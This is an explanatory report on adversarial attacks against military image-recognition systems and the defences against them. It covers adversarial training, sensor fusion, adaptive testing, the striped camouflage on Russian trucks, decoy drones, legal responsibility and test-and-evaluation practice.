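That defence is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the altered inputs. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

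Here x is a training image and y its correct label. The model f has parameters θ, and L is its loss. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as changes too faint for a person to notice. E is the average over the training images, and θ* is the set of parameters with the lowest average.

Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. With θ fixed, the software searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images and repeats the search on the adjusted model. The search approximates the attacker's best response, much as a trained opponent does for a game-playing program. Like that opponent, a limited search may miss the worst attack, so a model trained with a weak search learns to resist only weak attacks.

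### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small images that RAND used; CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes; or ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of larger photographs. The table gives averages for each group, and its last column is calculated from Bunzel's figures.

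| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Loss of ordinary accuracy | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8 levels in 255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 35% |
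| ImageNet, up to 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 15% |

If an attack always defeats an ordinary model, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by c points but gives an accuracy of r percent under attack, then adversarial training raises overall accuracy only when more than c/(c + r) of the images are under attack. For CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit, this break-even share is 7.6/(7.6 + 53.4), or about one image in eight. The share is higher if ordinary models sometimes classify attacked images correctly. A defender who cares much more about the disguised targets than about the other images should accept a lower share.

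For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use the published accuracy of a related design. Among exact matches only, the average accuracy losses range from 4 to 14 points. The compared models also differed in their training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gap.

How much ordinary accuracy a model loses in adversarial training depends partly on the method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that identify where a photograph was taken. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while a modified method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. The modified method reached 47.3 and 55.3 per cent accuracy under attack with a loss of less than 5 points, a limit that no version produced by plain training met. Plain training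 eventually reached 56.1 and 58.3 per cent under attack, but it overtook the modified method only after losing 13 or 14 points of ordinary accuracy.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that every adversarial training scheme it reviewed for object detectors also lowered their accuracy. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite a scheme that cut mean average precision on ordinary images by 36 per cent. They tried adversarial training themselves on a detector of cars seen from above, using only 780 training images. Training was unstable and the results were poor in every condition, including on unaltered images. An army with only a few hundred pictures of a new vehicle could have the same problem.

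### Why the protection is narrow

The formula covers only the changes in Δ. In most research on classifiers, the attacker can alter every pixel slightly, whereas a printed patch alters a few pixels a great deal. A model can therefore do well against slight changes to every pixel and still fail against a patch.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the set of attacks used to train object detectors. Training on small patches alone gave poor protection against patterns that cover a person's clothes. Doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the object for it to learn from. The researchers got better results by combining small patches with faint changes to the whole image. A person detector trained this way scored an average precision of 60.2 per cent against one clothing pattern, 29.7 points above the best earlier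 defence, and 56.4 per cent against another.

The detector had not trained on those clothing patterns, so its protection extended somewhat beyond the attacks used in training. But both patterns came from the same general method, optimising a texture against a detector. Training on such textures would not have helped against the Marines' cardboard box. Decoys pose a different problem, because the detector has to reject a fake launcher rather than recognise an altered one.

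KataGo's developers ran into a similar limit when they trained it on known ring attacks and new attackers then found other rings. The problem is harder for a recogniser because the rules of Go define every legal move, whereas nobody can write down a set Δ that contains everything an opponent might do to a truck.

### Combining sensors

A defender can also use several sensors, so that an opponent who deceives one still has to deceive the others. Zhang and colleagues imagined a US force using cameras, imaging radar and equipment that intercepts radio signals to search for a valuable enemy target. Software analyses each feed, a fusion system combines the detections, and people review any positive result. A printed patch would affect only the cameras.

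Suppose the target is a missile launcher, which the camera misses with probability 0.5, the radar with probability 0.4 and the signals equipment with probability 0.3. If these misses are independent and an alarm from any one sensor is enough, the system misses the launcher only when all three do:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

This is much better than the best single sensor, which misses 30 per cent. But using more sensors also produces more false alarms. If each of the three sensors raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites, the chance of at least one false alarm at an empty site is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

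A stricter rule reduces false alarms but finds fewer launchers. The table shows the expected results of searching 1,000 sites, 10 of which contain launchers.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers found | False alarms | Sites checked per launcher found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals equipment alone | 7.0 | 50 | 8 |
| Any one of the three sensors | 9.4 | 141 | 16 |
| At least two | 6.5 | 7 | 2 |
| All three | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

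A majority vote finds slightly fewer launchers than the signals equipment alone, because two weaker sensors can outvote it. Majority voting may still be the best rule if analysts are scarce.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which deceptions are easy. If any one of the three sensors can raise an alarm, an opponent must defeat all of them to hide a launcher, but a decoy needs to fool only one. If all three must agree, an opponent can hide a launcher by defeating one sensor, but a decoy needs a convincing appearance, radar echo and radio signal. A defender who expects many decoys should therefore require more agreement than one who is mainly worried about missing a real launcher.

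### When one countermeasure affects every sensor

The 6 per cent miss rate depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose instead that 28 of every 100 launchers are parked in metal barns with their radios off, and all three sensors miss them. Of the 72 outside, the camera misses 22, the radar 12 and the signals equipment 2. The sensors' overall miss rates are still 50, 40 and 30 per cent, so testing each sensor separately would reveal nothing unusual.

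The combined system, however, now misses about 28 launchers in 100 instead of 6. That is hardly better than the 30 the signals equipment would miss alone, and the analysts still must handle nearly three times as many false alarms. To discover this, testers have to point all the sensors at the same targets, including some that someone has tried to hide, and count how often the sensors fail together.

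Zhang and colleagues illustrate joint failure with a March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

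Zhang and colleagues take the car's collision to show that a case that is unusual for one sensor may also be unusual for another, which would defeat a majority vote among sensors. The collision is better evidence about how software should combine detections, because the car had detected something in the road but its software kept discarding the object's earlier positions when its label changed. US accident investigators reported that a later version of the software, which kept those positions, would have avoided the collision. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a military system keep a running record of each object, whatever its label.

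They did not test a fused system against an attack. They argued in 2022 that existing attacks were limited to one type of sensor, but opponents can combine methods, for example by putting a net over a vehicle and switching off its radio. Since then, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) has reported a patch that made a radar-image detector miss 41 per cent of objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite some studies in which models that combine types of data resisted attacks better, and others in which researchers attacked all the types at once. They list the resilience of such models as an open problem.

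Fusing several versions of one camera image is a weaker form of the idea. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing each image at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size may fail at another. But all the versions come from the same picture, so an attacker can look for a pattern that works at every size. The researchers did not test whether such a pattern exists.

### Models kept in reserve

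An opponent who captures a drone and copies its recogniser can optimise a pattern against that exact model. Zhang and colleagues considered guarding against this by keeping spare models "on the shelf". The developer divides the training data into several parts, trains a model on each and fields one of them. If an opponent seems to have stolen that model, the developer withdraws it and fields another, leaving the opponent with full knowledge of a model no longer in use.

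Splitting the training data among several models leaves each with less to learn from. In RAND's CIFAR-10 test, this weakened the defence even against an attacker with no inside knowledge. Under such an attack, a model trained on all the data was right 18 per cent of the time, while three models trained on a third of the data each were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time.

Under attack, a model trained on all the data was right 8 per cent of the time when the attacker had a copy and 18 per cent when the attacker did not. If the probability of theft is s, its expected accuracy is therefore 18 − 10s per cent. The reserve models stay at 10 to 12 per cent if the developer replaces a stolen one at once, so they are more accurate only when s is above roughly 60 to 80 per cent. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' advice to consider the method only when theft is very likely.

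Even then, splitting the data may not help. The developer could instead train a spare on the full data set. A thief would then know the spare's design and have a model trained on the same data. RAND tested a similar case and found accuracy of 10 per cent, about the same as for the split models. All of these figures are close to random guessing, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers also tried scrambling the pixels of each image in a secret way. This made attacks much less effective, but it reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. They left open what would happen once the attacker learned about the scrambling.

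### Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every proposed defence needs to be tested against adaptive attacks. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt the attack to the new version.

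A defence can look stronger than it is when each attack is scored separately. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of a set of images, but different halves. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves it with zero. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

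Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted attacks to thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. One defence combined several networks so that the others could correct a mistake by one. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57 per cent, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to under 5 per cent. Another defence cleaned up images before classifying them, but an attacker could still fool it by altering about 15 pixels, the same number as for an undefended model.

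Nearly all the designers had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, and others stopped searching too soon. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs its own attack. They also concluded that the published tests had not shown the underlying ideas to work, but they did not conclude that the ideas were worthless.

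One of the thirteen broken defences was a group of networks trained to make different mistakes. Two years after the attack, RAND's report cited the work on that defence as evidence that combining models is a powerful countermeasure. The networks all received the same image, so a single alteration could fool them all. A camera and a radar receive different inputs, so the attack does not refute the case for combining sensors, but the original work does not support it either.

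It is sensible to test a defence against both an opponent who knows everything about it and one who knows less, and to report the results separately. Most opponents know less, so a defence that stops uninformed attackers could be worth having. But equipment gets captured, and a defence that depends on secrecy can then fail across a whole fleet at once. The test with full knowledge shows how much the defender would lose if that happened.

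Wang, Lau and colleagues did this for their car detector. Their defence, ARMOR (unrelated to the airport patrol program of the same name), blacks out the background in training images and places random patterns on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself and to tolerate a patch. The random patterns replace the optimised ones used in adversarial training. The researchers used 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street and kept 63 for testing. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car was present. Detectors normally report an object when confidence is 0.50 or above.

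| Detector | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made with knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trained on images from the site | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, with random patterns | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Full ARMOR training | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Training on images from the site helped somewhat against an attacker who knew only the original detector, but not at all against one who knew the new version. Most of ARMOR's advantage over an informed attacker came from training on blacked-out backgrounds.

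The researchers then varied the informed attack in five ways. The strongest variant lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, so the 0.62 in the main results was too favourable. Those results also do not show how motion blur affects ARMOR. On blurred images with no patch, its confidence fell to 0.65, while the detector with ordinary site training stayed at 0.95. Because a drone's camera moves, this weakness could matter more in practice than the small loss on sharp images.

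Other studies of patches agree that informed attackers do much better, but disagree about which defences work against them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences. PAD, which finds and masks areas of an image that have the statistical traits of a patch, was one exception. In tests by Wang, Lau and colleagues, however, PAD left the detector's average confidence at 0.48 against the patch made for the original detector. It did worse against a patch made for the detector it was protecting, although nobody had adapted that patch to PAD. The researchers suspect that smooth patches look ordinary beside construction sites and other clutter. A defence that works in one setting can evidently fail in another, which is a reason to test it on the scenes where it will be used.

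*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses* also found that a defence with random steps was harder to attack, because the randomness made the attack harder to train. However, a defence may score well only because the tester's attack was too weak, and Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences that used randomness.

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack within its assumptions, including ones that nobody has thought of. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which compares a conventional detector's output with a separate check for objects and raises an alert if the check finds something that the detector missed. Its designers proved that it resists certain patches meant to hide objects, and it reduces ordinary performance by less than 1 per cent. The assumptions are narrow, though. Li and colleagues note that such guarantees have so far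 covered only very small alterations and make detectors slow. According to Wang, Lau and colleagues, ObjectSeeker, which also has a guarantee, fails when the attacker uses several patches or a large one.

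## How quickly each side adapts in the field

No defence covers everything an opponent might do, so anyone who fields a recognition system has to expect some countermeasures to work. The harm they do depends partly on how long they keep working. A new paint scheme on Russian trucks helps their crews for a week if Ukrainian developers can retrain their software in that time, but if retraining takes six months, the crews may have repainted the trucks before it ends.

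### From failure to fix

Somebody has to notice that the recogniser is failing, find out why, prepare a fix and get it to the units that need it. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a military AI system under attack. They counted noticing the failure and diagnosing it as one step.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing and diagnosing the failure | Highly variable |
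| Preparing a software fix, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Sending out a software update | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

These are rough guides, and the researchers cite no records of real repairs to support them. They compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept developing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat each other's. They conclude that a side had to quickly recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. Withdrawing a failing system makes sense for recognition software too, because crews who know about the failure can search by eye until the fix arrives. The comparison is weaker for issuing a replacement, since factories had to build new radar sets, whereas a software update can reach a whole fleet within hours.

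Noticing a countermeasure is the least predictable step because a missed target raises no alarm. In the RAND scenario, people review the system's positive detections but can look at only a small share of the raw sensor data, so they would soon find out about decoys but might never learn of a launcher the software had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues say that discovery depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks, or on statistical alerts. Suppose analysts check a sample of the raw images every 30 days. A countermeasure that starts at a random time will go unnoticed for 15 days on average if every check reveals it, and for 45 days if each check has an even chance of missing it.

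Zhang and colleagues think that updating a model to handle a specific example is often trivial once someone has found the problem. Their radar detector recovered almost completely after they retrained it on images with reflectors, but they had simulated those images. An army facing new paint may have to collect pictures of it before retraining.

### A model of the race

Suppose a fix reaches the field R days after the opponent first uses a countermeasure, and the opponent switches to a new one every T days. The recogniser then works poorly for the first R days of each period, or for the whole period if the fix takes longer than that:

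share of time degraded = min(1, R/T)

If an opponent changes its countermeasure every 60 days and a fix to the recogniser takes 180, the recogniser is always degraded, because the opponent has abandoned each countermeasure before the fix for it arrives. If a fix takes 6 days, the recogniser is degraded a tenth of the time.

The model also shows which delay is most worth shortening. In the table, preparing a fix takes two weeks and distributing it takes a day, which is within RAND's estimates if nobody needs retraining.

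| Days to notice and diagnose | Total delay, R | Time degraded if T = 60 | Time degraded if T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 days | 33% | 67% |
| 15 | 30 days | 50% | 100% |
| 45 | 60 days | 100% | 100% |

Against an opponent who changes every 60 days, noticing the problem after 15 days instead of 45 halves the time the system spends degraded. Distributing the update in an hour instead of a day would make almost no difference.

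In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described a worst case in which a team spends six months adapting a model and the opponent puts something else on its aircraft the next day (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Moore wanted a model's users to be able to label new images themselves and have it retrained. The US Navy set up its retraining project, AMMO, to shorten the same delay.

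Moore's opponent waits for a fix before changing anything, whereas the formula applies to an opponent who makes changes on a fixed timetable. If the opponent takes S days after a fix to notice it and introduce something new, each cycle lasts R + S days and the recogniser is degraded for R/(R + S) of the time. With R = 20 and S = 40, this is a third, the same as with a fixed 60-day timetable. Halving R to 10 would reduce it to a sixth on the fixed timetable but only to a fifth against the opponent who reacts, because each earlier fix also leads to an earlier change. In Moore's example, with R around 180 and S equal to 1, the recogniser is degraded more than 99 per cent of the time.

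Both versions are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume every change is new to the recogniser. If developers keep the old images in the training data, the recogniser should still handle the old patterns, and the opponent gains nothing by returning to them. If an opponent had only six usable paint schemes, an arbitrary number, and developers needed 20 days to adapt to each, the opponent could degrade the recogniser for 120 days in total. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. Training on one pattern might help the recogniser with the next, or the recogniser might learn each one narrowly, as KataGo did with rings of stones.

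Opponents also need paint and time to repaint a fleet. A slow rollout protects fewer trucks at first, but makes images of the new paint harder to collect. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that retraining a classifier for new paint would take thousands of images. If developers need 2,000 and their drones photograph 200 trucks a day, collecting them takes 10 days when every truck has the new paint and 100 days when one in ten has it, although in the second case the recogniser still works on the other nine. Developers may also be able to shorten the wait by adding the pattern to simulated trucks, since, as Newdick notes, they can train such software quickly in a digital environment.

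"Degraded" can mean anything from slightly worse to useless. If a recogniser normally finds 90 per cent of trucks, but finds 60 per cent when degraded and is degraded a third of the time, it still finds 80 per cent overall. Applying the model to a real conflict therefore requires knowing how far performance drops while the recogniser is degraded, as well as R and T.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

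In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with black-and-white stripes began to appear on social media. By 1 June, Newdick had collected images of two makes of truck, Ural and KAMAZ, in two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extended over the wheels and tyres.

RFE/RL treated the swirls as a later design and suggested that the patterns might already be evolving. That is possible, but the photographs appeared within days of each other, so different crews may have painted their trucks differently at the same time. The images therefore do not provide a value for T.

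The paint was probably aimed at the software on Ukraine's medium-range attack drones, especially the Hornet. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which summarises a report in *The Telegraph*, says that Hornets were doing serious damage to Russian supply lines 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front, and that their targeting was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a Russian blogger named the Hornet's guidance as the target. A Russian blogger also thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though he said that only combat would show whether it did.

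The experts disagreed as well. Geert De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the software's training data would "certainly" affect its performance. Humphreys thought the tactic might work better than many people realised, but that any one paint scheme would soon stop working. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military analysis site, saw no sense in copying the "dazzle" paint that the British navy developed in the First World War to make a ship's course, speed and distance harder to judge. In comments carried by УНІАН's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, it argued that machine vision does not work like an optical rangefinder.

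Defense Express is right about the difference, but that doesn't settle whether the stripes work. A recogniser can fail on a striped truck because its training images included none, whatever the stripes did to rangefinders in 1917. The site's stronger objection is that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Newdick also thought infrared sensors might be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said the result would depend on how the drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

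Human operators limit what the paint can achieve. Brave1 says a person always authorises strikes, and an *Economist* article republished in Spanish by Infobae reported that remote operators still flew most combat drones and that the markings were unlikely to fool them. But an operator may never look closely at a truck that the software has failed to flag, particularly when supervising several drones at once. Newdick suspected the paint was meant for this phase, when the software is searching for targets. If an operator does look, the stripes make the truck easier to see than ordinary green paint would.

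Retraining could turn the paint into a disadvantage. Newdick points out that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace-research organisation Project Ploughshares, warned in the *Modern Ghana* article that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. This risk is serious in this campaign because civilian and military vehicles share some roads.

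None of these accounts reports how often the drones' software recognised painted trucks compared with plain ones. The nearest figure comes from Tochnyi, a monitoring group that, according to Vesti.bg, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. That figure leaves out trucks the software missed, and the first photographs appeared only near the end of that month. Even a fall in strikes afterwards would not have shown that the paint worked, since the Russians might have sent fewer trucks or improved their air defences. A useful test would be to fly the same drone over a striped truck and a plain one on the same road, from the same heights, and count detections with each camera. Ukraine may well have done this, but it would have good reason not to publish the results.

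Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting, but would not discuss specifics. *The Economist* later quoted a Brave1 spokesperson as saying that Ukraine was adapting faster. If so, each new pattern might soon lose most of its protective effect. But Brave1 has an interest in saying this and did not say how long each fix takes, so the claim cannot be checked.

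### Tyres and decoy drones

Russian crews had tried a similar trick on aircraft. Around August 2023, satellite images showed bombers with tyres laid across their wings at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might confuse missiles that compare a target's appearance with stored images. It called the method cheap and improvised, and said its effectiveness was unknown. Other observers thought the tyres might offer some physical protection against drones.

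A year later, Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore's position makes the statement good evidence that the tyres can confuse some software, but Moore gave no recognition rates and described no missile that had missed because of them. Crews at Engels-2 also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, most likely to draw weapons away from the real ones.

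The evidence that decoy drones burden defenders is stronger than the evidence that they fool recognition software. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, alongside armed ones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that both types carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone gives an echo close to that of an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms and puts their price below $10,000.

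A Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded in part with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting. A Sting costs a quarter as much as the decoy, so the defender can afford to shoot down a drone without first working out whether it is real. This adaptation did not require a better recogniser, although decoys still use up interceptors and the crews' attention.

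Maurin served at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and saw Russian soldiers leave a bunker in response to a fake radio call. Maurin also proposes that decoys affect automated classifiers, but has not observed this. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, which makes the caution about this effect more convincing.

### Who answers for a misdirected weapon

A countermeasure that makes software miss a truck may not harm civilians, but one that makes it mistake something else for a target could kill them. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considers an army that hands out bags at a market. A pattern printed on the bags makes the enemy's automated gun turret fire on villagers. The army that made the bags caused the shooting, even though the turret's owner fired the shots.

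Under international humanitarian law, the side that carries out an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Tricking an enemy is generally lawful. If a trick sends a bomb into a house, the law would normally treat this as an attack by the side that dropped the bomb. But Kwik argues that a countermeasure can also be an attack, carried out through the opponent's weapon. The maker of the countermeasure would then have the attacker's duties.

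No treaty deals specifically with such countermeasures. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, holds a person who partially interferes with an opponent's weapon responsible if they knowingly direct it at a target of their choice, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, its owner seems to keep the attacker's duties. Kwik finds this reliance on intent striking, because two people could use the same pattern and cause the same deaths but bear different responsibility.

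Kwik proposes that responsibility should pass to the countermeasure's maker depending on whether the harm was foreseeable. Judging by results alone could hold people responsible for violence they could not have expected. Where the maker wants the weapon to fire on civilians or on its owner's troops, Kwik considers the countermeasure an attack. It is harder to judge a maker who wants only to protect their own tank and does not care what the weapon hits instead. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted to protect military targets, not to have homes destroyed. Under a foreseeability test, their responsibility would depend largely on how likely civilian deaths had seemed beforehand.

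The striped trucks are closer to ordinary camouflage, since the crews are trying to keep the drone from striking. Kwik considers it debatable whether hiding from a weapon can count as an attack, although it arguably does if it seriously weakens the opponent's military capability. The label the software gives the hidden object might also matter. Making soldiers invisible to a recogniser resembles camouflage, but making it classify them as Red Cross staff could amount to misusing a protected emblem. A crew with no access to the software may not know which of these it has done.

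Both sides have some duties regardless of which one counts as the attacker. Someone using a countermeasure must still take constant care to spare civilians, and may not use it when it will obviously cause a weapon to harm people indiscriminately in a crowded street. But if the countermeasure is not an attack, its user does not have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. The weapon's owner must keep monitoring it, make it resilient to interference, and step in if it becomes an unexpected danger to civilians.

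The owner must also allow for what the opponent can be expected to do, so it may matter legally as well as militarily when someone notices a countermeasure. An owner might reasonably say that nobody could have predicted the first mistake caused by a new pattern. That would be harder to say about the tenth if the owner knew about the pattern and left the weapon searching for targets on a shared road while developers spent weeks preparing a fix.

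## How test data is used to revise automatic target recognition

To correct a recogniser, developers need images of the things it got wrong and reliable knowledge of what those images contain. Combat supplies plenty of images, but often nobody can check what was in them. Armies therefore also hold trials, in which they put known vehicles in known places and fly the sensor over them.

### One revision, from trial to field

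Suppose an army's drones carry software that finds military trucks, and crews report that it misses some. The developers arrange a trial with military trucks and civilian vehicles, each carrying a satellite-navigation logger. The logs provide the ground truth, a record of where every vehicle really was. But if the camera's clock is two seconds out, a truck driving at 15 metres a second will appear 30 metres from its logged position, and its label will mark empty road. Trained labellers therefore check the labels against the video.

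Crews can also collect useful examples between trials. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, notes that some self-driving cars selectively save data from moments when the software and the driver disagree. A drone could do the same whenever its operator picks out a truck that the software has not flagged.

The developers train on some of the flights and keep the rest as a holdout set. They should hold back whole flights, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a model trained on one frame will too easily recognise targets in the next. The table shows invented results for the holdout flights.

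| Where the vehicle was | Military trucks | Found | Missed | Civilian vehicles | Wrongly flagged as military | Share of trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, clear weather | 500 | 485 | 15 | 500 | 15 | 97% |
| Open road, rain | 250 | 235 | 15 | 250 | 15 | 94% |
| Village street | 200 | 184 | 16 | 200 | 10 | 92% |
| Beside a tree line | 50 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 2 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 1,000 | 42 | 92% |

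This is a confusion table, which counts each kind of right and wrong answer. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives three common ways to summarise one. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. For the whole trial:

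accuracy = (920 + 958) / 2,000 = 93.9%

precision = 920 / 962 = 95.6%

recall = 920 / 1,000 = 92%

All three look good, yet the recogniser misses two thirds of the trucks beside trees. Accuracy hides this even when measured only beside trees, where it is still 64 per cent because the software correctly ignores 48 of the 50 civilian vehicles. The guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would almost always be right but useless.

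The 92 per cent average also depends on the trial having only one truck in twenty beside trees. In a war, the opponent decides where trucks park. If drivers learned to stop only at tree lines, the same software would find 32 per cent of stopped trucks. That figure comes from only 50 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 47 per cent, but even 47 per cent is far below the average.

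Real trials involve many more conditions. Four heights, four viewing angles, three kinds of weather, five backgrounds and four types of truck make 960 combinations, and seeing each one 50 times would take 48,000 labelled sightings. Testers normally try a selection of combinations and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense warns that this assumption can fail for learned models, because a small change in the input may sharply change the output. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately by searching for failures, using each test result to help choose the next test.

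Next the testers review the 34 cases where the system missed a truck beside the trees. Suppose in 4 cases the truck had already driven off and the label was wrong. In 6 others, branches hid most of the truck. The remaining 24 were in plain view, but the training data contained hardly any trucks parked against trees. New training images are needed only for these 24. Training on the wrong labels would do harm, and detecting the hidden trucks may require a different flight path or another sensor.

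Lowering the score at which the software reports a truck would be quicker and would recover some of the 24, but the software would flag more civilian vehicles in every setting. The developers could also add simulated trucks to real pictures of tree lines. Simulated images help only if they share the patterns that matter in real ones, and nobody knows in advance which patterns a model will rely on. The department therefore suggests comparing simulated and real images statistically and checking during training whether the model performs differently on them.

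Suppose the developers collect real images of trucks beside trees and retrain the model. They then test the old and new versions on newly recorded flights, because repeated tuning against one test set can make a model look better than it is. The new flights have the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones, and the old version scores the same on both.

| Where the truck was | Found by old version | Found by retrained version |
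|---|---|---|
| Open road, clear weather | 97% | 91% |
| Open road, rain | 94% | 92% |
| Village street | 92% | 91% |
| Beside a tree line | 32% | 84% |
| All, in the trial's mix | 92.0% | 90.9% |

Retraining made the recogniser slightly worse on average, but the new version finds more trucks than the old one whenever more than about 7 per cent of them are beside trees. An opponent who noticed the old version's weakness there could easily park more than that share beside trees. The army should probably field the new version, after checking its false alarms.

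The developers would also want to know why it lost six points on the open road. The simulated runner that trained only against its adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, and a recogniser that trains too heavily on new images may similarly get worse at recognising old ones. Regression tests check for such losses. For this reason, the National Academies want developers to evaluate a retrained model under both old and newly observed conditions.

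The developers usually have to convert the updated model to run on the drone's small processor, and the conversion can change some of its answers. Before releasing the update, they should therefore test the converted version, on the drone's own hardware if possible.

### Developmental and operational testing

Most of this work belongs to developmental testing, in which engineers and government testers check whether a system meets its technical specifications while it is still easy to change. Operational testing measures whether typical users can do their job with the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. A recogniser might find 84 per cent of trucks beside trees in a developmental test, but crews in a later operational test might switch it off because its false alarms keep interrupting them.

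The US Air Force has traditionally finished an aircraft's developmental testing before starting operational testing. An aircraft that fails the operational test goes back to the developers, and one that passes can enter service. According to the National Academies, several more years may go by before the Air Force declares that the aircraft can perform all its missions.

A recogniser may change many times over the years. If an operational test takes three months and developers release a new model every month, the results will describe a version that crews no longer use. Developers could avoid this by holding back each release until the results arrive, but crews would meanwhile be using a recogniser that the opponent may already have learned to beat.

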